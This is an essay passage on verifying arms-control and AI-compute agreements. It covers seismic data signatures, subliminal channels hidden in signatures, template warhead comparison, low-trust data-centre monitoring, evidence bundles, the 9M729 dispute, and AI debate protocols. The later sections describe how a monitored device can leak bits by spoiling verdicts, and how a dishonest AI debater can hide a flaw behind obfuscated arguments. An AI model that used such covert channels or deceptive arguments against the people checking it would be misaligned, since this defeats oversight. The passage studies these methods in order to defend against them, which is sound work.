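| The instrument measured the right object | An operator weighs the same full can twice | Unique tags on the cans, and surprise tests with cans of known content | Somebody copies a tag |
| Nobody altered the data | Somebody replaces today's reading with last month's | A digital signature, made inside the sealed instrument, that covers the time and a running number | Somebody gets into the instrument |
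| The records are complete | A tank or a whole plant is missing from them | Matching shipments to receipts, and searching for unlisted items | Nobody suspects the hidden place |
| The specification says what the parties meant | One side doesn't count plutonium in waste as missing | Both sides separately judge invented cases | Nobody thought of the case that matters |

Tags are an old idea in arms control. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* describes them as a way for inspectors to make sure that only permitted items are present. The running number in the second row reveals deletions, which signatures alone would not. If an operator deletes reading 4,812, the signatures on the others remain valid, but the numbers skip from 4,811 to 4,813.

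Negotiators can test the fourth assumption themselves, though no instrument can. Each delegation privately decides which of 200 invented cases violate the treaty, and then the delegations compare answers. If they would disagree about 2% of all possible cases, 200 cases chosen at random have a 98% chance of revealing at least one disagreement. But people invent the cases rather than drawing them at random, so the test will not reveal a dispute over a weapon that nobody has imagined yet.

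### A seismic station in the other side's territory

The mathematician Gustavus Simmons and his colleagues at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, spent nearly two decades working on the second assumption, that nobody altered the data. To verify a ban on all nuclear tests, each side would bury seismic stations in the other's territory. The textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes sensors in a steel tube at the bottom of a drill hole filled with concrete. The sensors would pick up most attempts to dig them out.

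The data still had to pass through the host's country to reach the inspecting state. The host could replace the recording of a test with one from a quiet day. Encrypting the data would prevent this, but then the host could not tell whether the station was also sending out military secrets. The inspecting state therefore needed data that the host could read but not forge.

Ordinary encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so a host who could read a message could also forge one. The inspecting state could reveal each key after the message had gone out, but the host would have to trust the inspecting state until then. The solution was to give the station a secret key for encrypting and everyone else, including the host, a different key that only decrypts. The encrypted message is then a form of *digital signature*, a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that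 anyone can check.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which the station adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit message and encrypts all 64 bits. The host decrypts the result and confirms that it contains only the expected message before passing it on. If the host makes up an encrypted message, there is only a 1 in 65,536 chance that it will decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros.

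The station's owner could also disown a genuine message, for example by claiming that an official had defected with the key and forged the message. The designers therefore had the station generate its own key after both sides had sealed it, so no official ever held a copy. To check for hidden functions, one side would build several stations and the other would dismantle some of them.

In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons linked several authentication channels, one for each party, so that a forgery would go undetected only if all the parties colluded. Each party had to trust only the part it had contributed. He called this "a complete technical solution" to trustworthy verification. But the paper assumes a sound measuring system and deals only with tampering with its data. If somebody shielded a sensor from the ground, its records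 would still be correctly signed, but they would show no ground motion.

Later work applied the same methods to the test-ban treaty's monitoring network. The Sandia paper *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended authenticating the data at all critical stations. Herrington reported in *Data surety demonstrations* that engineers could add the necessary hardware to existing equipment.

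### How a signature can hide a message

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a system the United States was considering in 1978 to show Moscow how many Minuteman missiles it had in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. Trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among the silos, and a Soviet sensor in each silo would report "missile" or "no missile" and sign the answer. Simmons realised that the signature could carry ten extra bits, enough to identify one silo in 1,000.

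He later showed how to do this with a signature scheme by the cryptographer Taher Elgamal. In a version with small numbers, the sensor's secret number is 7, and the numbers 5, 17 and 23 are public. To sign the message 1, meaning "missile", the sensor picks a number r, which is supposed to be random. The first part of the signature, x, is the remainder when 5ʳ is divided by 23. The second part, y, is the number for which 7x + r·y leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 22.

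- If r = 3, then x = 10 and y = 21, because 70 + 63 = 133 = 6·22 + 1.
- If r = 5, then x = 20 and y = 3, because 140 + 15 = 155 = 7·22 + 1.

Both signatures are valid for the same message, which the Americans can confirm by checking that 17ˣ·xʸ leaves a remainder of 5 after division by 23. But anyone in Moscow who knows the secret 7 can calculate r from x and y. The sensor can therefore use r to send a hidden number, and with numbers of realistic size the Americans could not tell r from a random number.

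Generating the key inside the sealed sensor would not solve this problem. The sensor could try one value of r after another until ten agreed bits of the signature matched the silo's number, which would take about 1,000 attempts on average. Simmons reported that by 1998 a signature in the most popular schemes could potentially hide a couple of hundred bits.

The remedy in *Nuclear Command and Control* is a scheme such as RSA, in which the signer doesn't choose a random number. Both sides still have to examine the algorithm. Simmons's simplest example was a rigged algorithm that appeared to have only one way to encrypt each message but had two, and the choice between them revealed one bit. Rewriting certificates in a standard form closes the same kind of channel.

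The United States never used the missile scheme. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that Simmons attributed this to cost, and that the National Security Agency, which had helped design the scheme, thought the leak would be easy to prevent. One of the blog's readers doubts some details of the story and suspects that Simmons confused Minuteman with the MX, though the mathematics doesn't depend on which missile it was.

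### When the question itself is secret

A sensor can sign its readings, but some claims depend on people's answers to questions about secret material. Suppose a state says it has a photograph that independent analysts would accept as proof that it dismantled a warhead. The photograph shows secret parts, so the state won't hand it over, and the inspecting state can't ask the analysts about it.

A zero-knowledge proof may not work for this claim, because the claim depends on an oracle, the analysts. The warhead passports can use one to show that a hidden record obeys the rules because those rules are pure calculation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no method can give zero-knowledge proofs for all claims that depend on an oracle, even if the checker is allowed to work much longer than the original computation took.

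The proof uses a table of random zeros and ones, which the checker can look up one entry at a time. The table has 20 columns and one row for every 20-bit label, or about a million rows. The generator claims that some row contains only zeros, and its secret is the label of that row. The chance that no such row exists is about 37%.

In that case, a cheat can pick any row, pretend that it is all zeros and otherwise do exactly what an honest generator would. The messages look the same as if the row really were all zeros, so the checker can expose the lie only by looking up that row in the real table, which requires knowing the label. A checker that reliably catches cheats will therefore also learn the secret of an honest generator.

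Having two AI systems debate the claim before a judge doesn't help. If both know the secret, either can reveal it. If only one knows it, the opponent and the judge together amount to a single checker, so the same proof applies.

The theorem concerns methods that must work for every possible claim, so a method may still work for particular claims. For example, checking a public register for an export licence might reveal nothing sensitive. Questions about secret photographs or warhead parts are much closer to the hard case, because asking them discloses the secret.

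### Having the oracle sign its answers

Chiesa and colleagues also show that the problem disappears if the oracle signs each answer together with the question. The inspected state shows the photograph to the analysts, who sign their verdict. It then keeps the photograph, the verdict and the signature, and sends a zero-knowledge proof that it has properly signed answers leading to the claimed conclusion. Checking a signature takes only calculation, so the checker never has to ask the analysts anything. The proof can be quick to check, and needs only a hash function for which nobody can find collisions.

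Signatures also help with small violations. In the earlier example of 1,000 launch sites, a 95% chance of catching at least one of two false labels took nearly 780 spot checks. If analysts sign every label, the generator can't change even one without forging a signature. The inspecting state never sees the signatures, so a dishonest analyst can't use them to send it hidden messages.

In exchange, the states have to let the signer see every secret photograph, and trust it to sign only genuine answers and protect the key. Anyone who stole the key could certify anything. Spot checks would give the inspecting state some chance of noticing a bribed analyst, but the state can't recheck the answers behind a zero-knowledge proof, because the proof doesn't contain them.

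Each government will want its own analysts to sign, because the inspected state would not show its secrets to a rival's analysts and the rival would not believe the inspected state's analysts. The treaty could require signatures from two analysts, one appointed by each side, who work in a guarded room and take nothing out. A false answer would then need both signatures, but either analyst could leak secrets or block an honest certificate by refusing to sign. Mixing photographs with known answers into their work would help expose a careless or corrupt analyst.

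The signature also doesn't show that the photograph is of the right site or was taken at the right time. A state with five pictures of a launch site might submit the only one taken while the launcher was away. The camera would have to sign each picture with its time and place, and the specification would have to define which picture counts.

### Comparing a warhead with a reference

Inspectors who want to know whether an object is a real warhead face a physical version of this problem. An information barrier measures the secret design and hides the result in electronics. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording it at all. Their method compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine:

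1. The host prepares several identical sets of neutron detectors and secretly *preloads* them, so that each detector starts with a count.
2. The inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the reference and which goes behind the object.
3. A neutron beam passes through each of them for the same length of time.
4. The inspectors read the final counts, which should be the same for every detector apart from random variation.

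Suppose the agreed final count is 5,000, and the reference lets about 1,800 neutrons through to one detector. The host preloads that detector with about 3,200, and a genuine warhead adds about 1,800, bringing the total to about 5,000. A denser part of the warhead might let only 600 neutrons through to another detector, so the host preloads that one with about 4,400. The inspectors see about 5,000 at both detectors and learn nothing about the warhead's shape.

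If a fake let 2,100 neutrons through to the first detector, the count would be 5,300. Random variation has a standard deviation of about √5,000, or 71, so the excess of 300 would be more than four standard deviations. The preloads need random variation too. If they were exactly 3,200 and 4,400, the two detectors' final counts would scatter by different amounts over repeated measurements, and inspectors could work out the preloads from the scatter.

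Because the inspectors choose at random, a host who preloads one set to suit a fake runs a 50% risk that this set will end up behind the reference and give the wrong counts. A host who tried this in ten separate comparisons would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of going undetected every time.

In 2016 the Princeton group tested the idea with arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. The detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they needed no electronics. In 2018 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a related method, based on gamma rays, to distinguish depleted uranium from lead in mock warheads. The results support the physics, but neither experiment used a real warhead.

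Secrecy holds only if the two objects match. If an honest host puts a genuine warhead slightly out of position, the differences in the counts could reveal part of the design.

A bigger weakness is that the method shows only that an object matches the reference. If the host supplies a fake reference and a hundred identical fakes, all hundred will pass. Inspectors can reduce this risk by taking the reference from a deployed missile that they choose during a surprise visit, since a state that depends on its missiles is unlikely to arm many of them with fakes. They then have to keep the reference under seal for as long as the treaty lasts.

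In May 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy had added a neural network to this kind of protocol, training it on simulated components to tell weapon-grade uranium from substitutes. A plastic wall with 400 holes would scramble the neutrons and hide the weapon's shape. Success on simulated components is limited evidence that the network would work on real warheads. Inspectors would also have to trust the network's training, which they don't have to do when they can count bubbles themselves.

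### Monitoring AI computers without a jointly trusted chip

An agreement on AI would need something similar for data centres, whose owners want to hide their models and their customers' data. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026 working draft) assumes that rival states will not manage to build a powerful chip they both trust. Researchers have hidden an attack in a chip by changing only the chemical impurities in the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

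In this design, both sides have to trust only simple analogue parts, such as optical splitters. In the simplest kind, fused glass fibres send the same light down two paths, and an inspector can examine them under a microscope. The monitoring works like this:

1. Splitters copy the traffic between a group of AI machines and the outside world, and the inspecting state's device hashes the copy.
2. The hashes go to the inspecting state. Another splitter gives the owner a copy of this outgoing signal, and the owner recomputes the hashes to make sure that the device is sending nothing else.
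3. The inspecting state later picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner feeds the original data into a guarded room in its own data centre.
4. Three sets of computers in that room, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, rerun the declared work.
5. A short verdict leaves the room only if all three agree.

The owner would have to fool the inspecting state's own computers to get a false verdict of compliance. The inspecting state would have to get data past the owner's comparison to steal it, and might try to hide it in the timing or colour of the light. The owner therefore converts each outgoing signal to electricity and back to light, and can send the signals on in batches. Another splitter lets the inspecting state confirm that the owner changed nothing else.

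Rerunning a large model takes fast chips that nobody can fully inspect. Each side therefore has a small trusted computer that gives the fast chip the inputs but does not give it the result the owner claimed. The small computer then compares the chip's result with the claimed one, which the chip can match only by doing the calculation.

A device can leak information by deliberately producing a wrong answer, which stops a verdict from leaving the room. This leak is hard to close completely. Cankaya counts each such fault as one bit and wants to limit how many occur. But a device that chooses which one of 1,000 verdicts to spoil can convey almost ten bits, as much as it took to identify a missile silo, so the limit would have to be very low.

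The design has not been built, and Cankaya published it to invite criticism. Nobody has yet made one of its filters as fixed circuitry, and engineers are still testing whether passive splitters work on the fastest links. A cosmic ray could cause a mismatch even if nobody cheated, and the draft leaves governments to decide how to investigate. Guards have to watch the site continuously, and the system provides no information about machines elsewhere.

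### Do certificates only relocate trust?

A sceptic could say that all these schemes only move the need for trust elsewhere. Instead of trusting the AI, the states trust a signature, then the key used to make it, then the sealed box that holds the key, and finally the people who inspected the box. With a reference warhead, they have to trust whoever chose it.

This is true, but the four assumptions in the table apply to any analysis. A human analyst who says that at most 5 kg is missing also relies on honest scales and complete records. If an AI does the analysis without a certificate, the governments have to trust the AI as well. A certificate removes the need to trust the AI, but the governments then have to trust a checker, some keys and perhaps a signer. That is usually a good exchange, because both sides can read a short checker or dismantle a sample of sealed boxes, and neither can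 do anything comparable with a large model.

The exchange can also increase the risk, since a signer who sees every secret may be more dangerous than the AI was. For claims that a few wrong answers can't change, spot checks are safer because nobody has to hold a signing key. The reply is also weaker for definitions and completeness, because they aren't part of a device that inspectors can take apart.

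Adding more safeguards helps only if they don't fail together. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. *Nuclear Command and Control* lists five checks that should have prevented this. The crews skipped or skimped on every one, and the book attributes this to people slacking off when they can rely on others.

A checker that never makes mistakes could encourage the same habit, because inspectors may examine a can's tag less carefully if they expect the program to catch any error. Both sides could guard against this by secretly swapping the tags on a few cans each year and recording how often their inspectors notice.

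## Organising evidence for questions that need judgment

No program can decide whether a biological research programme is peaceful, but it can check the file that a government submits to support its answer. An *evidence bundle* is a structured file of claims, records and arguments. A checker can test parts of it, and people have to judge the rest. The checker can confirm that:

- every record is authentic, meaning that it carries the signature of the sensor, laboratory or office it names
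- every calculation gives the same result when the checker repeats it
- every claim has support, such as a record, a calculation or a named person's judgment, and no chain of claims leads back to itself
- the bundle includes all the contrary evidence the other side supplied, with a reply to each item.

For the last test, each government signs a register of the hashes of everything the other submits, and the checker looks for each hash in the bundle. The checker can confirm that a reply exists, but not that it is adequate. The treaty also has to limit the number of submissions, or a state could hide an awkward question among 100,000 irrelevant documents.

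An AI can assemble most of the evidence bundle, including finding the one relevant line in thousands of shipping records. It may also cite a line that doesn't support the claim. The checker can confirm that the quoted line appears in the record, but a person has to read the line to judge whether it supports the claim.

### Building the bundle

A government could proceed as follows:

1. It writes down the question, the decision that depends on it, and how sure it has to be before it acts.
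2. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on a record, a calculation or one person's judgment.
3. It attaches the signed records and marks each step as *checked* or *judged*. A judged step names the person who made the judgment, the reasons, and anyone who disagreed.
4. It gives the other side a fixed period to submit contrary evidence, and replies to each item.
5. It publishes a hash of the finished file, so that nobody can change the file during the argument.

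Recording names shows when one analyst is behind several steps, which may then all contain the same mistake.

Engineers call an argument with this structure an *assurance case*, and use one to argue that a reactor or an aircraft is safe enough. In an invented example, a reactor's safety software passes 4,600 random tests without a failure. If it failed once in 1,000 uses on average, it would have about a 1% chance of passing them all. A checker can repeat that calculation, but somebody has to judge whether the tests resembled real emergencies and whether the testers would have recognised a wrong output. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) uses a similar nuclear example to show the problem with combining the facts in a test report and their interpretation in a single step. It separates the two and adds another argument about whether the testers did their work properly.

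### Do assurance cases persuade their own authors?

Critics such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson say that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed serious dangers.

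*Assurance 2.0* responds by making doubts part of the case. Engineers write down *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim could be false or an argument could fail, and answer each one. This works only if somebody looks hard for defeaters. In a treaty dispute, the rival government has a strong incentive to look, and it could use its own AI to argue against the bundle. It also has an incentive to keep inventing doubts, so step 4 needs its deadline.

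A tidy format can also make a weak case look strong. Suppose 90 steps in a bundle are checked and ten are judged. If the conclusion needs all ten judgments to be right, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 60%, even though the bundle looks 90% certain. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) proposes a way to measure confidence in each piece of evidence and use it to calculate confidence in the main claim, but describes the subject as an open research field. The inputs to such a calculation are themselves judgments, and rival governments will dispute them.

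### Two clues about a missile factory

The 60% figure assumes that the judgments are independent. A *Bayesian network* can handle cases where they aren't. It is a diagram with a box for each uncertain fact, arrows from each fact to those it influences, and a table of probabilities for every box. When somebody enters an observation, a program recalculates the probabilities of the other facts.

Suppose a treaty bans a type of land-based missile and allows an inspection when the probability of a violation is above 50%. Intelligence officers have two clues about a factory: an order for long-range engines and a photograph of long canisters. The ranges below cover both governments' views.

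| Probability | Range |
|---|---|
| The factory makes the banned missile, before anyone considers the clues | 10–40% |
| It orders such engines, if it makes the banned missile | 80% |
| It has such canisters, if it makes the banned missile | 90% |
| It orders such engines, if it doesn't | 5–10% |
| It has such canisters, if it doesn't | 10–20% |

With the values that most favour the accused state, 100 of 1,000 such factories make the banned missile, and 72 of those show both clues. The other 900 don't make it, but 18 of them show both clues by coincidence. So 72 of the 90 factories with both clues, or 80%, make the banned missile. The values that most favour the accuser give 99%. The conclusion holds across both sides' ranges, so the governments can agree on an inspection without agreeing on the numbers.

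Now suppose the accused state says the factory makes a permitted naval missile that uses the same engines and canisters. The network gets a new box for the naval missile, with arrows to both clues. The accused state says there is a 50% chance that the factory makes the naval missile if it doesn't make the banned one, and the accuser puts that chance at zero.

On the accused state's figures, 450 of the 900 innocent factories make the naval missile, and 324 of those show both clues, as do nine of the other 450. Only 72 of the 405 factories with both clues, or 18%, make the banned missile. The accuser's figures still give 99%, so the conclusion no longer holds across both ranges. A calculation that treated the clues as independent would give 24%, because it would leave out the fact that making the naval missile can explain both clues.

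The network also shows what to investigate. If the chance of naval production is below about 8.6%, the probability of a violation stays above 50% whatever the other disputed values are. Evidence about the naval missile would therefore help more than another photograph of canisters.

Each disputed number here pushes the answer in only one direction, so a checker has to calculate only the two extremes.

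### Letting a solver look for the disagreement

Larger networks can have thousands of table entries, and changing one may raise or lower the answer depending on the others. In *Confidence Analysis for Nuclear Arms Control* (2015), Beaumont, Evans and colleagues replaced disputed probabilities with unknowns and gave the network to an automated solver. The group came from Imperial College London and AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads.

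The solver looks for permitted values that would overturn the conclusion. If it finds some, anyone can enter them and confirm that the conclusion fails. If none exist, the conclusion holds however the parties settle their dispute. In *Constrained Bayesian Networks*, Beaumont and Huth (2017) call a statement that is true for all permitted values a "must" judgment, and one true for at least some a "may" judgment. They warn that if the permitted ranges contradict one another, every "must" judgment is true. As with the contradictory plutonium records, the remedy is to require at least one set of values that fits all the constraints.

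The group's main example is an inspection with information barriers like Kütt and Glaser's. The inspectors use one or two of the host's devices and examine others for tampering. In *An in-depth case study*, Beaumont, Day and colleagues asked whether examining five devices instead of one was worthwhile. The answer depends on the inspectors' skill, so the researchers varied the probability that the inspectors were good at finding tampering from zero to two-thirds, separately for each option.

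The conclusion did not hold over that whole range. In Beaumont and Huth's version of the calculation, examining five devices rather than one could raise the chance of finding tampering by 31 percentage points or lower it by 7. Examining five was always better, by 3 to 14 points, when they limited the probability of good skill to between 0.467 and 0.667. It was also always better if the inspectors were equally skilled at examining one device and five. The result reverses only if inspectors are much worse at examining five devices than one, which could happen if a small team had to divide its time.

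The method can also rank disputes by their importance. Moderate changes to the assumed make-up of the plutonium moved the chance of a green light only from 66% to 71%. Doubt about the door monitor, which is meant to stop anyone bringing in a substitute source, moved it from 56% to 79%. Negotiators with limited time would therefore do better to discuss the door monitor than the plutonium. These percentages are a poor guide to real inspections, since the group chose some of the probabilities arbitrarily. The solver also takes the network's structure as given, so it can't find an explanation that nobody has included in the network, such as the naval missile.

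### The 9M729 missile

A similar argument about a naval missile helped end the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The treaty allowed longer test flights from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft.

The American case appears in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a statement from late 2018. According to Coats, Russia first flew the 9M729 cruise missile from a fixed launcher to "well over 500 kilometers", then flew the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. According to The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018), the earlier long flights made the missile illegal as soon as Russia put it on a mobile ground launcher. The Congressional Research Service (2018) quotes the American finding that all missiles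 of that type, and all their launchers, were therefore banned.

Russia denied any violation. It publicly acknowledged the missile in November 2018. The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018) reports that Russia accused Washington of inventing the charge to learn about Russian missile technology. Coats said Russia kept demanding details to find out how the United States had detected the tests.

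In January 2019 Russia showed journalists and officials the container and launcher of its 9M729 missile, and said its range was 480 km. A Russian general added that all surface-to-surface missiles tested at the site from 2008 to 2014 had flown less than the treaty limit. *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), a post on a specialist blog about Russian nuclear forces, notes that the briefing's table left out naval missiles, so the general's statement may not have covered them. But the United States had said the 9M729 itself made the long flights. The post argues that Washington should have said plainly whether the general was wrong.

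A bundle for the American case could have looked like this:

| Claim | What a program could check | What people had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A missile flew over 500 km from a fixed launcher | The distance, calculated from tracking data | Whether the American data were genuine |
| Russia put a missile on a mobile ground launcher | That both sides' statements agree on this | Very little, since Russia showed the launcher |
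| Both were the same type of missile | Whether the recorded dimensions match | Whether any differences made it a different type |
| The missile was therefore illegal | That the treaty's rule follows from the other three claims | Whether both sides read the rule the same way |

The dispute was mainly about the first and third claims. The United States gave Russia some information privately, but the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) notes that the State Department's public report that year contained no details of the missile's capabilities. Other governments therefore could not repeat the calculation.

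The United States could have committed to its tracking data when it first made the accusation public in 2014, and Russia could have committed to a log of its tests, but either could have committed to false figures. No certificate could have settled whose records were true, or whether the missile in the long flights was the one Russia later deployed. Signed data from a sensor both sides trusted, or an inspection of the missile's fuel tank, would have helped, but the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

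Some of the American evidence was about motive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* quotes a government report that cites Russia's secrecy, its failure to explain the tests and its earlier complaints about the treaty. A bundle should mark inferences from such facts as judged, since an honest state might also dislike a treaty and keep its missile tests secret.

Stronger evidence of the range came after the treaty ended in 2019. *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*, a 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes fragments stamped "9M729". Ukrainian prosecutors say that a 9M729 fired in October 2025 flew more than 1,200 km. Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs of the fragments were taken, but one of its reporters saw a stamped piece. If the Ukrainian figure is right, the American claim is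 much more credible. Russia could still say that it extended the missile's range after the treaty ended.

### How sure is sure enough?

In the first version of the factory example, the lowest probability was 80%, which was enough for a treaty that required 50%. If one government insisted on 90%, the same evidence would no longer be enough, and the governments could not use a calculation to choose between the two thresholds.

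Nancy Gallagher studied American test-ban policy from Eisenhower to Clinton and found that the usual American assumptions about verification had hindered stable agreements. Daley draws on her work to argue that "adequate" verification is a political settlement. Instruments have measurable detection limits and false alarm rates, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

The two superpowers also wanted verification for different reasons, a disagreement that better seismometers would not have resolved. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the United States considered promises to disarm empty without controls, while the Soviet Union considered controls without disarmament a form of espionage.

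Uncertainty is also useful to people who oppose a treaty for other reasons. *The politics of verification* (1993) claims that American opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties of seismic monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw. In Daley's more even-handed account, a country really could muffle a test in a large cavity, but opponents assumed that this would be easy and supporters stressed how hard it would be. The same assumptions affect how governments interpret the Lop Nor tremor.

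Daley expects better monitoring to increase both demands for verification and fears of spying. An AI that can detect a hidden training run from power and chip records can also use them to work out how quickly a rival could mobilise its computers. The rival therefore releases less data, which leaves more uncertainty. Domestic critics use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and makes the rival more afraid of spying. Better monitoring can therefore make agreement harder.

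This argument is plausible but untested, because nobody has negotiated such an agreement. A certificate that reveals one bit could weaken the first link, since the rival would have less to fear from releasing it. Daley proposes a similar idea, *filterability*, under which the monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected state verify what the system collected and kept. He expects this to slow the cycle but not stop it, because intelligence agencies will combine whatever they receive with other sources.

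He also recommends joint testing before negotiating positions become fixed. Government scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. Governments could likewise agree on the smallest violation they need to detect, how quickly, and with what probability, before they know which answers would favour them in a particular dispute.

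### Who takes the decision

The INF Treaty had a Special Verification Commission for compliance disputes. It met about the 9M729 missile in November 2016 and December 2017 without resolving the dispute. Delegations in such a commission have to agree, so an accused state can block a finding against itself. Each government then decides for itself whether the other has complied. In the United States, Coats explained, intelligence agencies analyse the evidence, but policy officials from several departments make the final determination. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

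Larger organisations can decide by vote, as the IAEA's 35-member board did in 2025 when it found Iran in breach despite Iran's objections. The board can also refer a case to the UN Security Council, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action. A voting body therefore offers little protection against a violation by one of them or a close ally.

A two-party commission could still make good use of a bundle. The checker would list the judged steps on which the delegations disagree, and the network would show which of those steps could change the conclusion. The commission could then order a joint measurement, arrange a visit or clarify a definition. A deadline would also help, since the United States raised the 9M729 missile with Russia for more than five years before withdrawing from the INF Treaty. If the delegations still disagreed at the deadline, they could publish the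 parts of the bundle that contain no secrets, along with each side's judgments and reasons. Other governments could then see which assumptions they would have to accept to believe either side.

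## Opposing AI systems arguing before a shared judge

A government that receives a rival's evidence bundle will probably have its own AI look for flaws in it. AI safety researchers have studied similar contests, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. They study them as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Under a treaty, each AI would argue its own state's case and challenge the other's, and a judge that both sides had inspected would decide.

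| Judge | What it can decide | How both sides can inspect it | How a state could mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small program | One step of a calculation | They read the code | By exploiting a bug or supplying false records |
| Modest AI model | An argument in words | They confirm that they hold the same copy, and test it | By practising on its copy until an argument works |
| Human panel | An argument or a photograph | They agree on the members and question them | By using rhetoric, or by relying on national loyalty |

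Inspection means much less for the AI model than for the program.

### Twenty rounds and one check

The method works best when both governments run the same agreed program on the same records and get different answers. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a protocol for a client who hires several computers and trusts none of them. The client can get the right answer as long as at least one computer follows the protocol.

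Suppose two states disagree about the output of a program that adds up eight shipments of plutonium, of 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 kg. The first state says the total is 31 kg and the second says 33 kg. The judge asks both for their running totals after the fourth shipment. Both answer 9 kg, so the disagreement must come later. After the sixth shipment, the first says 23 kg and the second says 25 kg. After the fifth, both say 14 kg. They therefore disagree about adding the sixth shipment, so the judge adds its 9 kg to 14 kg, gets 23 kg and rejects the total of 33 kg.

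Finding the disputed step among eight took three questions. Each extra question doubles the number of steps the method can handle, so 20 questions are enough for just over a million steps.

A real program has more in its memory than one running total, so in the version that *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes, the parties compare hashes of the whole memory. At the disputed step, one party sends only the memory entries that the step reads or changes, with sibling hashes to prove they are genuine, and the judge runs the step. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes a shorter exchange, in which the parties compare several points in each round. With 100 points a round, they can find the disputed step among a million in three rounds.

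*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a prototype for Windows programs, which its designers tested on live cloud servers. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), refereed delegation protocols are simpler and much more efficient than protocols for a single untrusted prover, and competing parties use one commercially.

The program has to give exactly the same result on every machine, or honest parties will disagree too. Large neural networks often give different results on different chips because the chips round numbers differently. The judge also has to see some of the data, so the method suits shared seismic recordings better than sealed warhead records.

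### From calculations to arguments

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar contest for questions that need human judgment. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave more true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting.

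Suppose a factory orders long-range engines, and one state's AI argues from this that the factory is making a banned missile. The other state's AI replies that the engines went to a shipyard for a permitted naval missile, and cites a shipping record. The accuser's AI points out that the shipment left the factory a week before the engines arrived. The judge only has to compare two dates, although the full case might include thousands of documents.

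An opponent can also help catch small violations. A few random checks would probably miss two false labels among 1,000 launch sites, but an opposing AI that has found one can point to it, and the analysts then check one photograph. If it hasn't found either, the false count stands, so how far analysts can trust an unchallenged claim depends on how well the opponent searched.

In theory, debate between perfect players lets a judge with limited time settle any problem in PSPACE. Chen and colleagues note that this remains true when the answer depends on an oracle, whereas their own single-prover protocols cover only restricted kinds of problem.

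In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two opposing agents chose the pixels. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't falsify them. Treaty evidence would need similar protection against falsification, such as a digital signature from the sensor.

### Flaws that are too hard to find

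The 2018 theory assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) removed that assumption and proved that a fixed number of human judgments can be enough, however long the computation is. But the debaters have to write out their reasoning in enough detail that people could, in principle, check all of it.

A dishonest AI can exploit shorter arguments. Suppose an inspected state's AI claims that 39 kg of plutonium is stuck in a factory's pipes, and supports this with 10,000 difficult estimates. The opposing AI may be sure that the total is wrong but unable to find the false estimate. If the rules require it to identify that estimate, it will probably lose. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

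In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the opponent's task. The prover still divides its claim into smaller ones, but the opponent, called the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that it can't find the flaw itself, it can't show that the estimator's probabilities are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation.

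An honest prover can still lose if its argument is delicate. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 independent claims to all be true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99%. Even if every claim is true, so that each estimate is off by only one percentage point, the conclusion gets a probability of about 37%. If the conclusion required only at least 60 of the claims to be true, the same estimates would make it almost certain. The protocol rejects delicate arguments even when they are true, which protects the inspecting state but could leave an honest inspected state without a proof.

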